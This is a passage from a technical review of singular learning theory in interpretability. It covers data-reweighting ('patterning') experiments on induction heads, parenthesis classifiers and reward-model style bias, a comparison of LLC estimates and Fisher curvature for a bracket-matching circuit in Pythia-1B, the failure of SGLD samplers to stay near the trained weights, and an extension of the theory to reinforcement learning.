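In this transformer, only the attention heads carry information between particles, so it needs them to work out collisions. When Hitchcock and colleagues varied only the heads' parameters, the susceptibility was positive early in training, meaning that more collisions raised the average loss, and later became negative, meaning that more collisions lowered it. The sign changed just as the error on colliding particles fell rapidly. When the researchers varied all the parameters, the susceptibility stayed flat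 and did not indicate that the transformer had learned to work out collisions.

In both systems, the overall measurement did not detect the ability of interest. Useful signals appeared only after the researchers singled out critical sites in one system, and collision force and attention heads in the other. The researchers had to know what the networks were supposed to learn, although they needed no labels for features inside them. They did not systematically test how much the results depend on the sampler's settings.

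## Changing the training data to test and use the measurements

Most of the evidence linking degeneracy to structure is that the two change at about the same time during training, but something else, such as parameter growth, could have caused both changes. A stronger test is to predict how changing the training data will affect the network and then retrain it, as Hitchcock and colleagues did with their percolation model.

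To test whether the formation of an induction circuit gave a model its ability to use earlier text, researchers have to interfere with the formation itself. As Barez and colleagues explain, ablating an induction head in a finished model shows only that the finished model needs the head. Olsson and colleagues interfered with the formation in 2022 by changing the architecture so that an induction circuit could form within a single layer.

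Changing the data is another option, but it needs a suitable control. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used a different method to find the training examples that most influenced induction heads. Deleting those examples delayed or suppressed the heads, while deleting random ones had a negligible effect. Adding influential examples made the heads form sooner. The heads eventually reached similar scores either way, so these examples mainly affected when the heads formed.

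### From a desired change to new training weights

Patterning is a procedure for choosing which training data to change. George Wang and Daniel Murfet introduced it in *Patterning* as the reverse of interpretability, in that researchers start with the structure they want and calculate which data should produce it.

1. Train a network on the original data.
2. Choose some observables, such as the refined LLCs of the attention heads. Measure how each would respond to extra weight on each training example. These susceptibilities form a matrix χ, with a row for each observable and a column for each example.
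3. Write the desired change in the observables as a list of numbers, dμ.
4. Calculate the change in the examples' weights, dh = χ† · dμ, where χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ.
5. Train a new network on the reweighted data.

Reweighting the data by a small dh changes the observables by approximately χ · dh, up to a constant factor. Step 4 solves for dh. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many reweightings would work, and the pseudo-inverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squares.

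Suppose there are two observables and three examples, and the aim is to raise observable A by 1 without changing B.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of extra weight on A | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Effect of extra weight on B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Calculated change in weight | +2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

Increasing example 1's weight and reducing example 2's weight both raise A. But reducing example 2's weight also lowers B, so example 3's weight has to fall by the same amount to compensate.

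The calculation is exact only for infinitely small changes. When the data affect the target only weakly, it also requires large changes in weight, which magnify any errors in the measured susceptibilities.

### Speeding up and suppressing the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried patterning on the small two-layer language model. Baker and colleagues had found that the second principal component of the model's susceptibilities separates the induction circuit from the other heads. When that component is the target, the formula reduces to reweighting each token by its position along the component.

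They simplified this further by changing the loss weights only at the end where induction patterns are common. They multiplied the loss on tokens far enough towards that end by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each multiplier.

| Weight on induction-like tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no induction heads formed |
| 1 (ordinary training) | Usually one induction head, sometimes two |
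| 2 | Induction heads formed earlier and were stronger |
| 4 | As with 2, and often three induction heads |

The results went in the predicted direction, but this was not a demanding test. A model that gets no training signal from repeated sequences is unlikely to learn to continue them, so anyone who knew what induction heads do could have predicted the same result. Wang and Murfet compared the new models with ordinarily trained ones. A harder test would have compared them with models trained using a simple rule that selects repeated pairs of tokens, or using the same weights assigned to random tokens.

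Suppressing induction also changed how the heads responded to word parts, numbers and opening brackets. All three reweighted settings gave a higher loss on ordinary text than the unmodified one. The measurements took about 500 times as much compute as training the model, because Wang and Murfet needed susceptibilities for every token in about 4,000 steps' worth of training data.

They also edited the training data by hand to test the "spacing fin", the group of spacing tokens visible in plots of this model's susceptibilities. When they replaced runs of spaces with single spaces, the fin's tokens spread out and lost their arrangement. When they replaced many closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50, a similar fin appeared for brackets. The fin therefore depends on long runs in the training data and is not just an artifact of the plotting method.

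### When the data change matters

These experiments changed the data for the whole of training. Lee and colleagues instead gave induction tokens four times their normal weight for only 500 steps, starting at a different point in each run. Every run had the same starting parameters and data order, so only the timing of the extra weight differed.

Extra weight in the first 1,500 steps delayed the induction circuit or stopped it from forming properly. Between steps 2,000 and 2,500 it had little effect on the timing, and after step 4,000 it made the circuit form much sooner. Lee and colleagues had expected timing to matter because, in an unmodified run, the covariance between the losses on different induction tokens began to rise quickly after about step 2,000. This suggested that the model was starting to handle those tokens in a shared way. All the runs started from the same parameters, so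 the exact steps may not apply to other models.

A toy network shows why the same data can help at one time and hurt at another. It learns the properties of plants and animals, starting with the broadest distinctions. While it is learning to tell animals from plants, training on "dog" also improves its predictions for "sparrow". Later, when it is learning to tell mammals from birds, training on "dog" makes those predictions worse. Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern by retraining without "dog".

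In a separate run of Pythia-14M with frequent checkpoints, the standard attention score for induction heads began to rise slightly earlier than the covariance did, so the covariance is not necessarily an early warning.

### Choosing between two algorithms

Wang and Murfet's second experiment tests the LLC more directly. Small transformers learned to classify sequences of up to 40 parentheses as correctly or incorrectly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in an invalid order. A network could therefore score perfectly in training either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two counts. A network that checks nesting rejects the omitted sequences, while one that only counts accepts them, so testing on these sequences shows which rule a network learned.

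Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, so the posterior should favour the one with the lower LLC. To encourage one rule, researchers should add data that raise the LLC of the other.

Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training sequences in 30 existing networks. They then compared the three networks that did best on the omitted sequences with the three that did worst. Under simplifying assumptions, the pseudo-inverse formula weights each sequence by the difference between its susceptibilities at the two solutions. The incorrect sequences with the largest differences were of two recognisable types:

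- "almost nested" sequences, which would be valid without two extra closing parentheses at the end;
- "almost equal" sequences, whose counts differ by two and which spend much of their length with more parentheses closed than opened.

They generated thousands of new sequences of each type, substituted them for ordinary incorrect sequences, and trained 100 networks on each dataset.

| Training data | Change in estimated LLC | Average accuracy on omitted sequences |
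|---|---|---|
| Original | n/a | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | Fell for both, but much more for nesting | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" data, all 100 networks learned to count. This is strong evidence for the method, because the predicted change in LLC occurred and the predicted change in behaviour followed. The "almost equal" data also shifted the networks in the intended direction, but by lowering the LLC of nesting rather than raising the LLC of counting, as Wang and Murfet had expected the data to do.

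Both results make sense in hindsight. In an "almost nested" sequence, the order is correct until the very end, so checking it helps little and the network needs an accurate count. Checking the order is easier than counting in an "almost equal" sequence, because the order is badly wrong while the count is nearly right.

The prediction may have failed because the intervention was too large. Only about 500 in 100,000 random sequences are "almost nested", but they made up more than a third of the incorrect examples in the new dataset. A formula for infinitely small changes may not hold that far from the original data.

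The results also support only the direction of the Bayesian prediction. Changing the LLCs changed how often training found each solution, but the posterior does not predict the proportions. With 200,000 training examples, an LLC difference of 1 would give posterior odds of 200,000 to one, ignoring the formula's smaller terms. Yet training on either the original data or the "almost equal" data produced a mixture of both solutions.

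### Reducing style bias in a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a much larger network, a reward model with a practical fault. A reward model scores the answers a language model might produce, and developers use these scores to train the language model. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Many reward models give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers, even when they are wrong.

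RM-Bench, a public test, measures this bias by presenting correct and incorrect answers in short, detailed, and detailed and formatted styles. The correct answer is more elaborate in the easy split, the styles match in the normal split, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in the hard split. A model that relies on style will do well on the easy split and badly on the hard one.

The researchers trained a reward model from Google's open model Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs of answers. They used its losses on the easy, normal and hard splits as observables and set a target of (2, −1, −2), meaning a higher loss on the easy split and lower losses on the other two. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, so they swapped the better and worse answers in those pairs. A second version used 15 observables, one for each split in each of five subject areas. The table gives average accuracy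 over five runs, in percent.

| Test | Ordinary training | Three observables | Fifteen observables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three observables, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the hard split and fell by 14.0 on the easy one, so the overall score barely changed. Some drop on the easy split is expected, because style no longer helps the model there. But accuracy on the normal split did not improve, so the model became less dependent on style without getting better at recognising correct answers.

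The effect also varied by subject. For chat questions, accuracy on the hard split rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, close to the accuracy on the easy split. For code, it rose by only 0.3 points, leaving a large gap between the two splits.

The method's weights had a modest correlation with length (−0.23). To test whether the method simply gave less weight to pairs where the better answer was longer, Wang and colleagues trained a model with weights based only on length. It scored 72.0% on the hard split but only 46.3% on the easy one, and lost 9.4 points on RewardBench 2, a separate test. This was a single untuned run, so a better length-based rule might do well.

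### A side effect and its source

The three-observable version greatly reduced accuracy on one kind of RM-Bench question, those that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response is to answer them. On the easy split of these questions, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Because every training pair has its own weight, the researchers could look for the cause of the fall. They suspected pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. These 2,112 pairs made up 2.8% of the data and had an average weight of 0.27, against 0.97 overall. More than a quarter had negative weights, so swapping their answers trained the model to prefer the refusal. When the researchers reset all 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained, the fall shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on the hard split remained.

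The version with 15 observables also avoided most of the damage, but it lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, while the corrected three-observable version lost 1.4. On that test, having a person diagnose the problem and make a simple correction worked better than using a more detailed target.

### Reusing the weights in other models

Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs. Wang and colleagues therefore tried the same weights on other models without repeating the calculation. The table gives the changes in accuracy for the three-observable version, in percentage points.

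| Model | Hard | Easy | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +14.2 | −14.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | −17.7 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 | −16.0 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | −2.1 | −0.6 |

The weights worked as well in smaller and larger Gemma models as in the original, so developers could calculate them on a small model and use them on a large one. The gain for Meta's Llama model was less than twice its standard error. The weights therefore seem to depend on the model family or training set-up as well as on the data.

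### What the reward-model result is evidence for

RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, so the gain on the hard split partly reflects training towards that benchmark. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, but the researchers consulted it when choosing their settings. The intervention was far too large for the linear formula to be reliable. Taken literally, the settings specified a drop of about 2 in the loss on the hard split, although a model that scored every answer equally would have a loss of only 0.69. Wang and colleagues say the theory supplies a direction for the reweighting, and that the reweighting's success at this strength is an experimental finding.

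People also supplied the labels that defined the goal. They had decided which RM-Bench answers were correct and which styles to compare, and the researchers then chose which losses should rise or fall. Only the step linking the training data to that goal was label-free, since it needed no labels for which training pairs were long, formatted or refusals.

The observables were benchmark losses, not LLCs or measurements of particular components. The experiment therefore shows that posterior covariances can help choose data, but it gives little evidence about whether they reveal a network's internal structure. It also lacked a comparison with weights from ordinary influence functions, which estimate the effect of training examples without sampling a posterior. The parenthesis experiment is better evidence about degeneracy, although it too relied on known answers, because Wang and Murfet used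 the omitted sequences to sort the networks.

### The research groups and the choice of target

Much of this research comes from one group of collaborators. Timaeus began with a focus on singular learning theory and developmental interpretability, and Wang and Murfet both worked there when they introduced patterning. In June 2026, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that Timaeus researchers and members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team had founded a nonprofit called Sequent. Two weeks after the launch, Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that it would be renamed Resolution because another start-up was already called Sequent. The reward-model study came from Resolution. The organisation has since received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

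In its founding statement, Resolution says that learning theory might provide "the knobs" (when to intervene to influence a model's behaviour) but not their settings (what that behaviour should be). It hopes that scalable oversight, a set of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge, will help with the settings.

*Patterning* proposes stating some goals as limits on a network's internal responses, such as requiring that no component respond to patterns of deception in the data. Susceptibilities could then help researchers find data that enforce the limit, but someone would first have to decide which patterns count as deception.

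## Checking the geometry against a known bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

The parenthesis networks in the patterning experiment were small and learned only one task. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied a similar skill in Pythia-1B, a general language model with a billion parameters. They first intervened on the model to find the components that match brackets, without using geometry. They then measured the loss landscape around every component throughout training and compared these measurements with the intervention results.

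Another question in the study is whether the LLC provides information beyond ordinary curvature. Researchers already use the Fisher information to judge which parameters matter. If the Fisher information fully explains the LLC estimates, the more elaborate theory behind the LLC has little practical advantage in models of this size.

### The task

The inputs are strings of correctly nested brackets, such as ( [ ] ), with two or four bracket types and a limit on nesting depth. If the next token is a closing bracket, it must match the most recent bracket that is still open.

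A short algorithm matches brackets using a stack, a list that changes only at one end. It adds each opening bracket's type to the top and removes the top entry at each closing bracket. After ( [ ] ( the stack holds two round brackets, so the next closing bracket must be round. The algorithm gives the stack's exact contents at every position, so researchers can check whether the network represents them.

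The main measurements used 128 strings with four types of bracket and 5,475 closing brackets to predict. At the end of training, the model's most probable token was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. In 77% of its errors, it predicted an opening bracket, which is usually legal at that point. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

### The circuit and its checks

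Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each position separately, for a total of 144 components. Ji and colleagues ablated each one by setting its output to zero. They also started from an ablated model and restored components one at a time until the model recovered 80% of its original preference for the correct closing bracket over a random wrong one. They used attention patterns, probes and further interventions to assign roles to 26 components.

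| Stage | Components | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first layer's MLP and all eight of its heads | Encode the current token |
| 2 | Five MLPs and three heads in the next five layers | Update the stack |
| 3 | Five heads in later layers | Read which type of bracket to close |
| 4 | One MLP | Turn that type into a closing bracket |
| 5 | The MLPs of the last three layers | Adjust the final prediction |

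The MLPs in the fifth stage partly counteract the others. For each of these MLPs, removing the part of its output that favours particular closing brackets raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points.

To check these roles, Ji and colleagues fitted small sets of directions in the activations to particular quantities, such as 24 directions to the stack and three to the answer. They fitted the directions on 256 strings and tested them on 384 new ones.

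| Directions removed | Accuracy | Accuracy after removing random directions instead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | n/a |
| Stack directions, from the stage 2 components | 14.8% | 58.4–62.6% |
| Answer directions, from 15 later components | 39.3% | 60.4–61.8% |

This is good evidence that the model uses these directions. A probe alone would have been much weaker evidence, because a probe could predict nesting depth from the untrained model with an R² of 0.86.

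The circuit's boundary is less certain. The 15 components in the last check appear to include seven heads that are not among the 26. Roles also changed during training. On strings with two types of bracket, one stage 3 head helped considerably at step 1,000, but by the end, removing it slightly improved the model's preference for the correct bracket.

### What the estimate measures when the loss is quadratic

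The study measures the geometry using a loss defined as the divergence between an altered model's predictions and the checkpoint's own, averaged over the closing-bracket positions. Every checkpoint is an exact minimum of this loss, as with the behavioural loss of Bushnaq and colleagues. The second derivatives of the loss at the checkpoint form the Fisher information matrix, whose eigenvalues μ are the curvatures in a set of perpendicular directions.

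Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic, so that moving a distance u in one of these directions raises it by ½μu². The localized posterior is then a bell curve in that direction with variance 1/(nβμ + γ), and the average rise in loss is ½μ/(nβμ + γ). Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

λ̂ = ½ · Σ sμᵢ / (1 + sμᵢ), with s = nβ/γ

Ji and colleagues write s as τr², where τ is the inverse temperature nβ and the radius r = 1/√γ is how far the sampler typically moves in each direction when the loss does not constrain it. They call twice this estimate a soft rank because a direction can count partially toward the rank.

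The table applies the formula to three directions with curvatures of 10, 0.1 and 0.001.

| s | From μ = 10 | From μ = 0.1 | From μ = 0.001 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00495 | 0.00005 | 0.0000005 | 0.0050 |
| 100 | 0.4995 | 0.4545 | 0.0455 | 0.9995 |
| 100,000 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.4950 | 1.4950 |

When s is small, the estimate is close to half of s times the Fisher trace, which is the sum of the curvatures. The largest curvature supplies 99% of it. When s is large, every direction with curvature well above 1/s contributes about one half. Doubling the largest curvature to 20 almost doubles the first estimate, to 0.0099, but leaves the last one at 1.4950. The same procedure can therefore measure total curvature or count directions, depending on its settings.

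For whole Pythia models, Urdshals and colleagues used settings that correspond to s = 0.1. At this value, a direction on a quadratic loss would need a curvature of 10 to contribute even ¼, half its full amount.

Higher-order degeneracy could make the LLC differ from curvature. Ji and colleagues prove that the two agree when the number of independent ways a component's parameters can change the predictions is constant near the checkpoint. This number is the rank of the Fisher matrix, and the LLC is then half of it. The condition can fail for one component even if it holds for the whole network. For example, the loss (y + x²)² has an LLC of ½ at the origin. If y belongs to a different component and stays fixed at zero, the remaining loss is x⁴, which has no curvature there but an LLC of ¼.

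### How much lies beyond curvature

To find out how much these higher-order terms matter in practice, Ji and colleagues took random draws around each checkpoint and kept only those that preserved the model's predictions. They rejected any draw that changed the predictions by more than 0.02 in divergence, the loss by more than 0.1 or accuracy by more than two points. They also rejected any draw that moved a weight matrix by more than half the typical size of its weights.

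The most detailed measurements covered 33 components, the 26 in the circuit and seven others. When the draws moved weights by about 2.5% of their typical size, the average loss differed from the quadratic prediction by 0.04%. For moves of 10% the difference was 0.65%, and for moves of 20% it was 2.5%. With s at 10,000, higher-order terms typically made up 0.03% of the LLC estimate. So curvature accounts for almost all of the estimate inside the region where the model keeps its predictions.

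These measurements don't determine the true LLC, because they stop well short of the limit that defines it. The estimates also showed no sign of converging. Raising s from 100,000 to 1,000,000 multiplied the typical estimate by four, and the next two tenfold increases multiplied it by 6.7 and 8.4. The curvatures have no clear gap between large and small values, so the number of directions that seem to matter depends on the chosen cutoff.

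The quadratic formula needs no sampler, which is a practical advantage. An attention head in Pythia-1B has 2.1 million parameters and an MLP has 33.6 million, so their Fisher matrices are too large to write out in full. Ji and colleagues instead estimated the spread of the eigenvalues by repeatedly multiplying each matrix by random vectors. They did this for all 144 components at all 154 public checkpoints.

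### Which measurements follow causal importance

Geometry and ablation should be related because a component's parameters affect the predictions only through its output. If later parts of the network come to depend more on that output, both the Fisher trace and the ablation effect should grow.

For each component, Ji and colleagues compared the geometry with how much ablating that component changed the model's predictions. Many quantities drift in the same direction during training, so they also compared changes between neighbouring checkpoints. They used partial rank correlations to control for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. They chose their settings on six checkpoints and calculated the correlations on the other 148.

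The table gives median correlations between changes in three geometric measurements and changes in ablation effects. The count is the quadratic estimate with s set to 1,000,000. The study calls this the "large-temperature" estimate, although the large value is the inverse temperature. The gain Fisher measures how strongly predictions respond to slightly scaling a component's whole output up or down.

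| Measurement | Own ablation effect | Median ablation effect of all components | Own effect, 26 circuit components | Own effect, other 118 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Count | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The Fisher trace follows ablation effects fairly well, and the correlation was positive for 97% of the components. But a component's trace matched the whole model's typical ablation curve almost as well as the component's own curve, so the trace mainly follows a trend the components share. Some of the match is specific to the component, since pairing its trace with a random other component's ablation curve lowered the correlation to 0.26.

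One reason for the shared trend is that a component's trace depends heavily on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. They attributed 44% of the change in the trace to weights downstream of the component, 35% to weights upstream and only 21% to the component's own. The traces rose late in training, even though the changes in the components' own weights would typically have lowered them.

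The count is much more specific to its component, but it barely follows the growth of the components known to carry the bracket skill. The 0.09 result is the most discouraging in the study for anyone hoping to watch a capability form. Ji and colleagues suggest that these components grew stronger along directions that already mattered. This can happen in a model whose output is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean cθ, where θ = 1 after training. Its LLC is ½ for any nonzero c, but ablating θ by setting it to zero produces a divergence of c²/2, which rises from 0.5 to 50 as c grows from 1 to 10.

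However, the circuit correlations for the trace and the count are not directly comparable, because those for the count also control for the Fisher trace, while those for the trace do not control for the count. Some of the growth that the count seems to miss may therefore have been attributed to the trace.

The gain Fisher has by far the highest correlations, but it is almost a small-scale version of ablation. It measures the effect of slightly changing an output's scale, whereas ablation scales the output to zero. The Fisher trace adds almost nothing once the gain Fisher is known, with a remaining correlation of 0.07.

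### The match at the end of training

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues also estimated the LLC of every component with a more reliable sampler, which rejects some moves so that its draws follow the intended distribution. The estimates ranked the components in roughly the same order as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64 overall, 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs.

This result is stronger evidence for curvature than for the LLC as a count of directions. The sampler's settings correspond to s = 10, where the formula is close to its small-s form, and the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the Fisher trace.

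On brackets in natural text, the correlation with ablation fell to 0.16, and among the heads it was −0.18. The natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial one, and nobody had identified the circuit on natural text. The model still uses some of the same mechanism there, since removing the stack directions lowered its accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%.

The choice of units also affects the comparison. The main analysis measured each movement relative to the typical size of the weights. When Ji and colleagues instead allowed every parameter to move by the same absolute amount, the correlations rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. In theory the LLC does not depend on the units, but estimates at a finite scale do. The low correlation for natural text in the main analysis may therefore be due partly to the units and partly to the text.

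### Eight heads that cover for one another

The eight heads in the first layer show what can go wrong when researchers measure components one at a time. The table shows how much ablating the heads reduced the model's preference for the correct closing bracket, measured as the difference between two logits. This difference was about 3.5 in the intact model at steps 32,000 and 143,000.

| Training step | Fall after ablating all eight | Sum of the falls after ablating each alone |
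|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000 each head seemed unimportant on its own, but the model depended heavily on the heads as a group. The formula a + b − ab behaves the same way when a and b both equal 1. Setting either parameter to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. If a and b move from 1 by u and v, the squared error is u²v². This is zero when only one parameter moves, so separate LLCs for a and b would also miss the dependence.

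For the real heads, changes in the sum of the eight Fisher traces correlated at 0.71 with changes in the sum of the individual ablation effects, but at only 0.03 with changes in the joint effect. This contrast is exaggerated because the first correlation measures the effect by the divergence in predictions and the second by the preference for the correct bracket. When both use the preference for the correct bracket, the correlations are 0.22 and 0.03, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. The summed traces still give no useful indication of the joint effect.

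Measuring the heads together did not solve the problem, because the gap between the joint LLC estimate and the sum of the separate estimates does not indicate how redundant the heads are. On a quadratic loss, the joint estimate cannot exceed the sum, and it is lower when the components affect the predictions in overlapping ways. At the end of training, the joint estimate was 3.90 and the sum was 4.14, a gap of 5.8%. At step 32,000, when the heads compensated for one another far more, the gap was only 2.1% and could have been sampling noise.

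Researchers would also have to know which components to group. The model has 10,296 possible pairs and far more groups of eight. A conventional SGLD sweep did give a hint, since it ranked all eight heads among the top 23 components at the end of training.

Ji and colleagues also measured how changing one component's output alters the network's response to a change in another's, which is information the Fisher matrix does not contain. On three new batches of strings, this measure's correlation with the non-additive part of the effect of ablating both components was between 0.14 and 0.16 for 43 pairs from the circuit, compared with about 0.05 for matched pairs. This is weak evidence that higher-order geometry reflects causal structure, but the LLC need not capture it. In an example they solve exactly, the interaction between two components can be made arbitrarily large without changing the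 Fisher matrix or the LLC.

### How far the usual sampler moves the weights

The finding with the widest consequences concerns SGLD, the sampler used for most LLC estimates. Ji and colleagues tested several settings, each with 48 sampling chains that covered five components and the whole model at four checkpoints. The table compares three of these settings. The last column gives the loss on closing brackets when the sampler varied the whole final model. Before sampling, that loss was 1.38.

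| Settings | Movement relative to typical weight size | Chains that preserved the predictions | Loss during sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak localization, γ from 0.012 to 0.1 | 4.8 times | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Standard settings, γ = 100 | 3.0 times | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Very strong localization, γ = 1,000,000 | 0.08 times | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

With weak localization, noise alone explains much of the movement. Each of the 160 steps for a head adds noise with a variance of 0.000025, so by the end the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.063, more than twice the size of a typical weight (about 0.024). Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.83, so the sampled models had lost almost everything they had learned.

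The standard settings failed in a different way. The gradient lowered the model's loss on the bracket strings below the checkpoint's, which made at least 21 of the 24 LLC estimates negative. When localization was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the loss had almost no influence on the draws. Ji and colleagues conclude that researchers should restrict the draws directly instead of tuning the sampler.

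Distant draws can also make an LLC curve look like an upside-down copy of the loss curve. This happens if noise raises the loss to about the same high level at every checkpoint, because the estimate subtracts the checkpoint's own loss from that level. Across all 154 checkpoints, the weakly localized estimates for the whole model had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of its loss. After step 2,000, a constant level explains the estimates much less well.

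This is a reason to be cautious about earlier estimates in large models. Urdshals and colleagues measured a rise in the LLC during the training of most Pythia models, and falling loss could explain part of it. The distances in the table do not apply directly to their work, because their sampler adapts its steps to each parameter. But their localization would still let the sampler settle about 0.058 from the checkpoint along a flat direction, more than twice the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B. Their estimates may still be useful for judging how well a model withstands large disturbances, which would fit their results on compression, but less informative about the landscape close to the checkpoint.

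The problem need not affect every earlier result. Hitchcock and Hoogland could check their samplers against exact LLCs. In the small regression transformer, the LLC fell while the model was still improving, so that curve cannot simply be an inverted loss curve. Wang and colleagues also relied on SGLD draws in their reward-model study, and they argue on theoretical grounds that averages over those draws reflect the geometry around the trained model. That argument would be weaker if the draws were far from the trained model, but the reduction in style bias would stand because the researchers tested it by retraining.

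Weakly localized SGLD estimates still carried some information despite their distant draws. After the usual adjustments, they had a correlation of 0.46 with how well a probe could read the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket, which no local measurement tracked. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in the estimates and in the probe's performance had a correlation of only 0.02, so the two shared a slow trend but did not change at the same moments.

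### Limits of the study

The study covers one model and one artificial task. Most results come from a single batch of strings, although a second batch gave almost identical Fisher traces. Ji and colleagues tested the circuit most thoroughly at the final checkpoint but compared it with geometry throughout training, and some components had different roles earlier in training. They did not check whether the adaptive samplers that Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend would stay closer to the checkpoint.

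Pythia-1B learns to match brackets gradually and incompletely, so the study could not test whether geometry reveals the sudden appearance of a skill. The study came out in November 2026, and nobody appears to have published a reply or repeated the measurements.

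## A gridworld agent whose policy forms in stages

Most of the networks discussed so far predict or classify. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues extended singular learning theory to reinforcement learning, in which a network chooses actions and training makes rewarded actions more likely. They tested it on a simulated mouse that moves around a small grid containing a piece of cheese. The study appeared in January 2026, and a revised version with somewhat different settings followed in November.

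The experiment is relevant to dispositions because the mouse can do well for different reasons. When the cheese is in the top-left corner, an agent that always heads for that corner behaves like one that heads for the cheese. Their behavior differs only when the cheese is elsewhere.

### Regret in place of loss

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions. The return of a trajectory is its total reward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor once for every step of delay. The mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.98, reaching it in 10 moves gives a return of 0.83, and reaching it in 20 gives 0.68.

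Regret is the gap between the best achievable average return and the average return of the current policy:

G(w) = R_max − R(w)

To build a posterior over policies, Elliott and colleagues needed a substitute for the probability of the data, because a reward is not a prediction. They borrowed a principle from control theory that treats a cost like a negative log probability. This gives

p(w | data) ∝ exp(−n · Gₙ(w)) · φ(w)

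where φ is the prior and Gₙ is the regret estimated from n trajectories. They also cite a theorem by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker that singles out this form, because it gives the same result whether a learner processes the data all at once or one piece at a time.

The trajectories may come from earlier versions of the agent, which behaved differently. Averaging their regret would describe those earlier versions, not the policy under consideration. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each trajectory's regret by a ratio of probabilities:

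Gₙ(w) = (1/n) · Σ [q_w(τᵢ) / q_wᵢ(τᵢ)] · g(τᵢ)

Here g(τᵢ) is the regret of trajectory τᵢ, q_w is its probability under the new policy, and q_wᵢ is its probability under the policy that produced it. The environment's contribution cancels in the weight q_w/q_wᵢ, which therefore depends only on the action probabilities. If the old policy chose each of two moves with probability 0.5 and the new one would choose each with probability 0.9, the weight is (0.9/0.5)², or 3.24.

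The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. Over 20 such moves the weight would be about 127,000, so a few trajectories could dominate the sum. The experiment avoided this by collecting new episodes with the current policy, both during training and when estimating the LLC.

Using these definitions, Elliott and colleagues proved that the free energy formula holds with regret in place of loss. A posterior over policies should therefore concentrate first on simple, high-regret policies, then shift to complex, low-regret ones as trajectories accumulate.

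### What the proof requires

The proof assumes a bounded parameter space, episodes of limited length, and action probabilities that vary analytically with the parameters. The policies that supply the data must also give every action a nonzero probability, or computing the weights could require dividing by zero.

A less familiar condition is that, near an optimal policy, no episode can earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting point. A reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability breaks this condition, because the average return is 0.5 and an episode that earns 1 has a regret of −0.5. The condition holds if actions have fixed consequences, as they do in the grid, and the network can represent an optimal policy. One of the paper's assumptions was corrected after Edmund Lau found an error in its original formulation.

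The agent in the experiment does not quite meet the theorem's conditions. Its network uses ReLU, which is not analytic because it has a kink at zero. It also computes action probabilities with a softmax, which never returns exactly zero, so the agent can approach an optimal policy but never reach one. This is an example of the wider objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the exact results need exact degeneracy. The experiment tests whether the theory's pattern appears outside the conditions of the proof.

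### The mouse and its three policies

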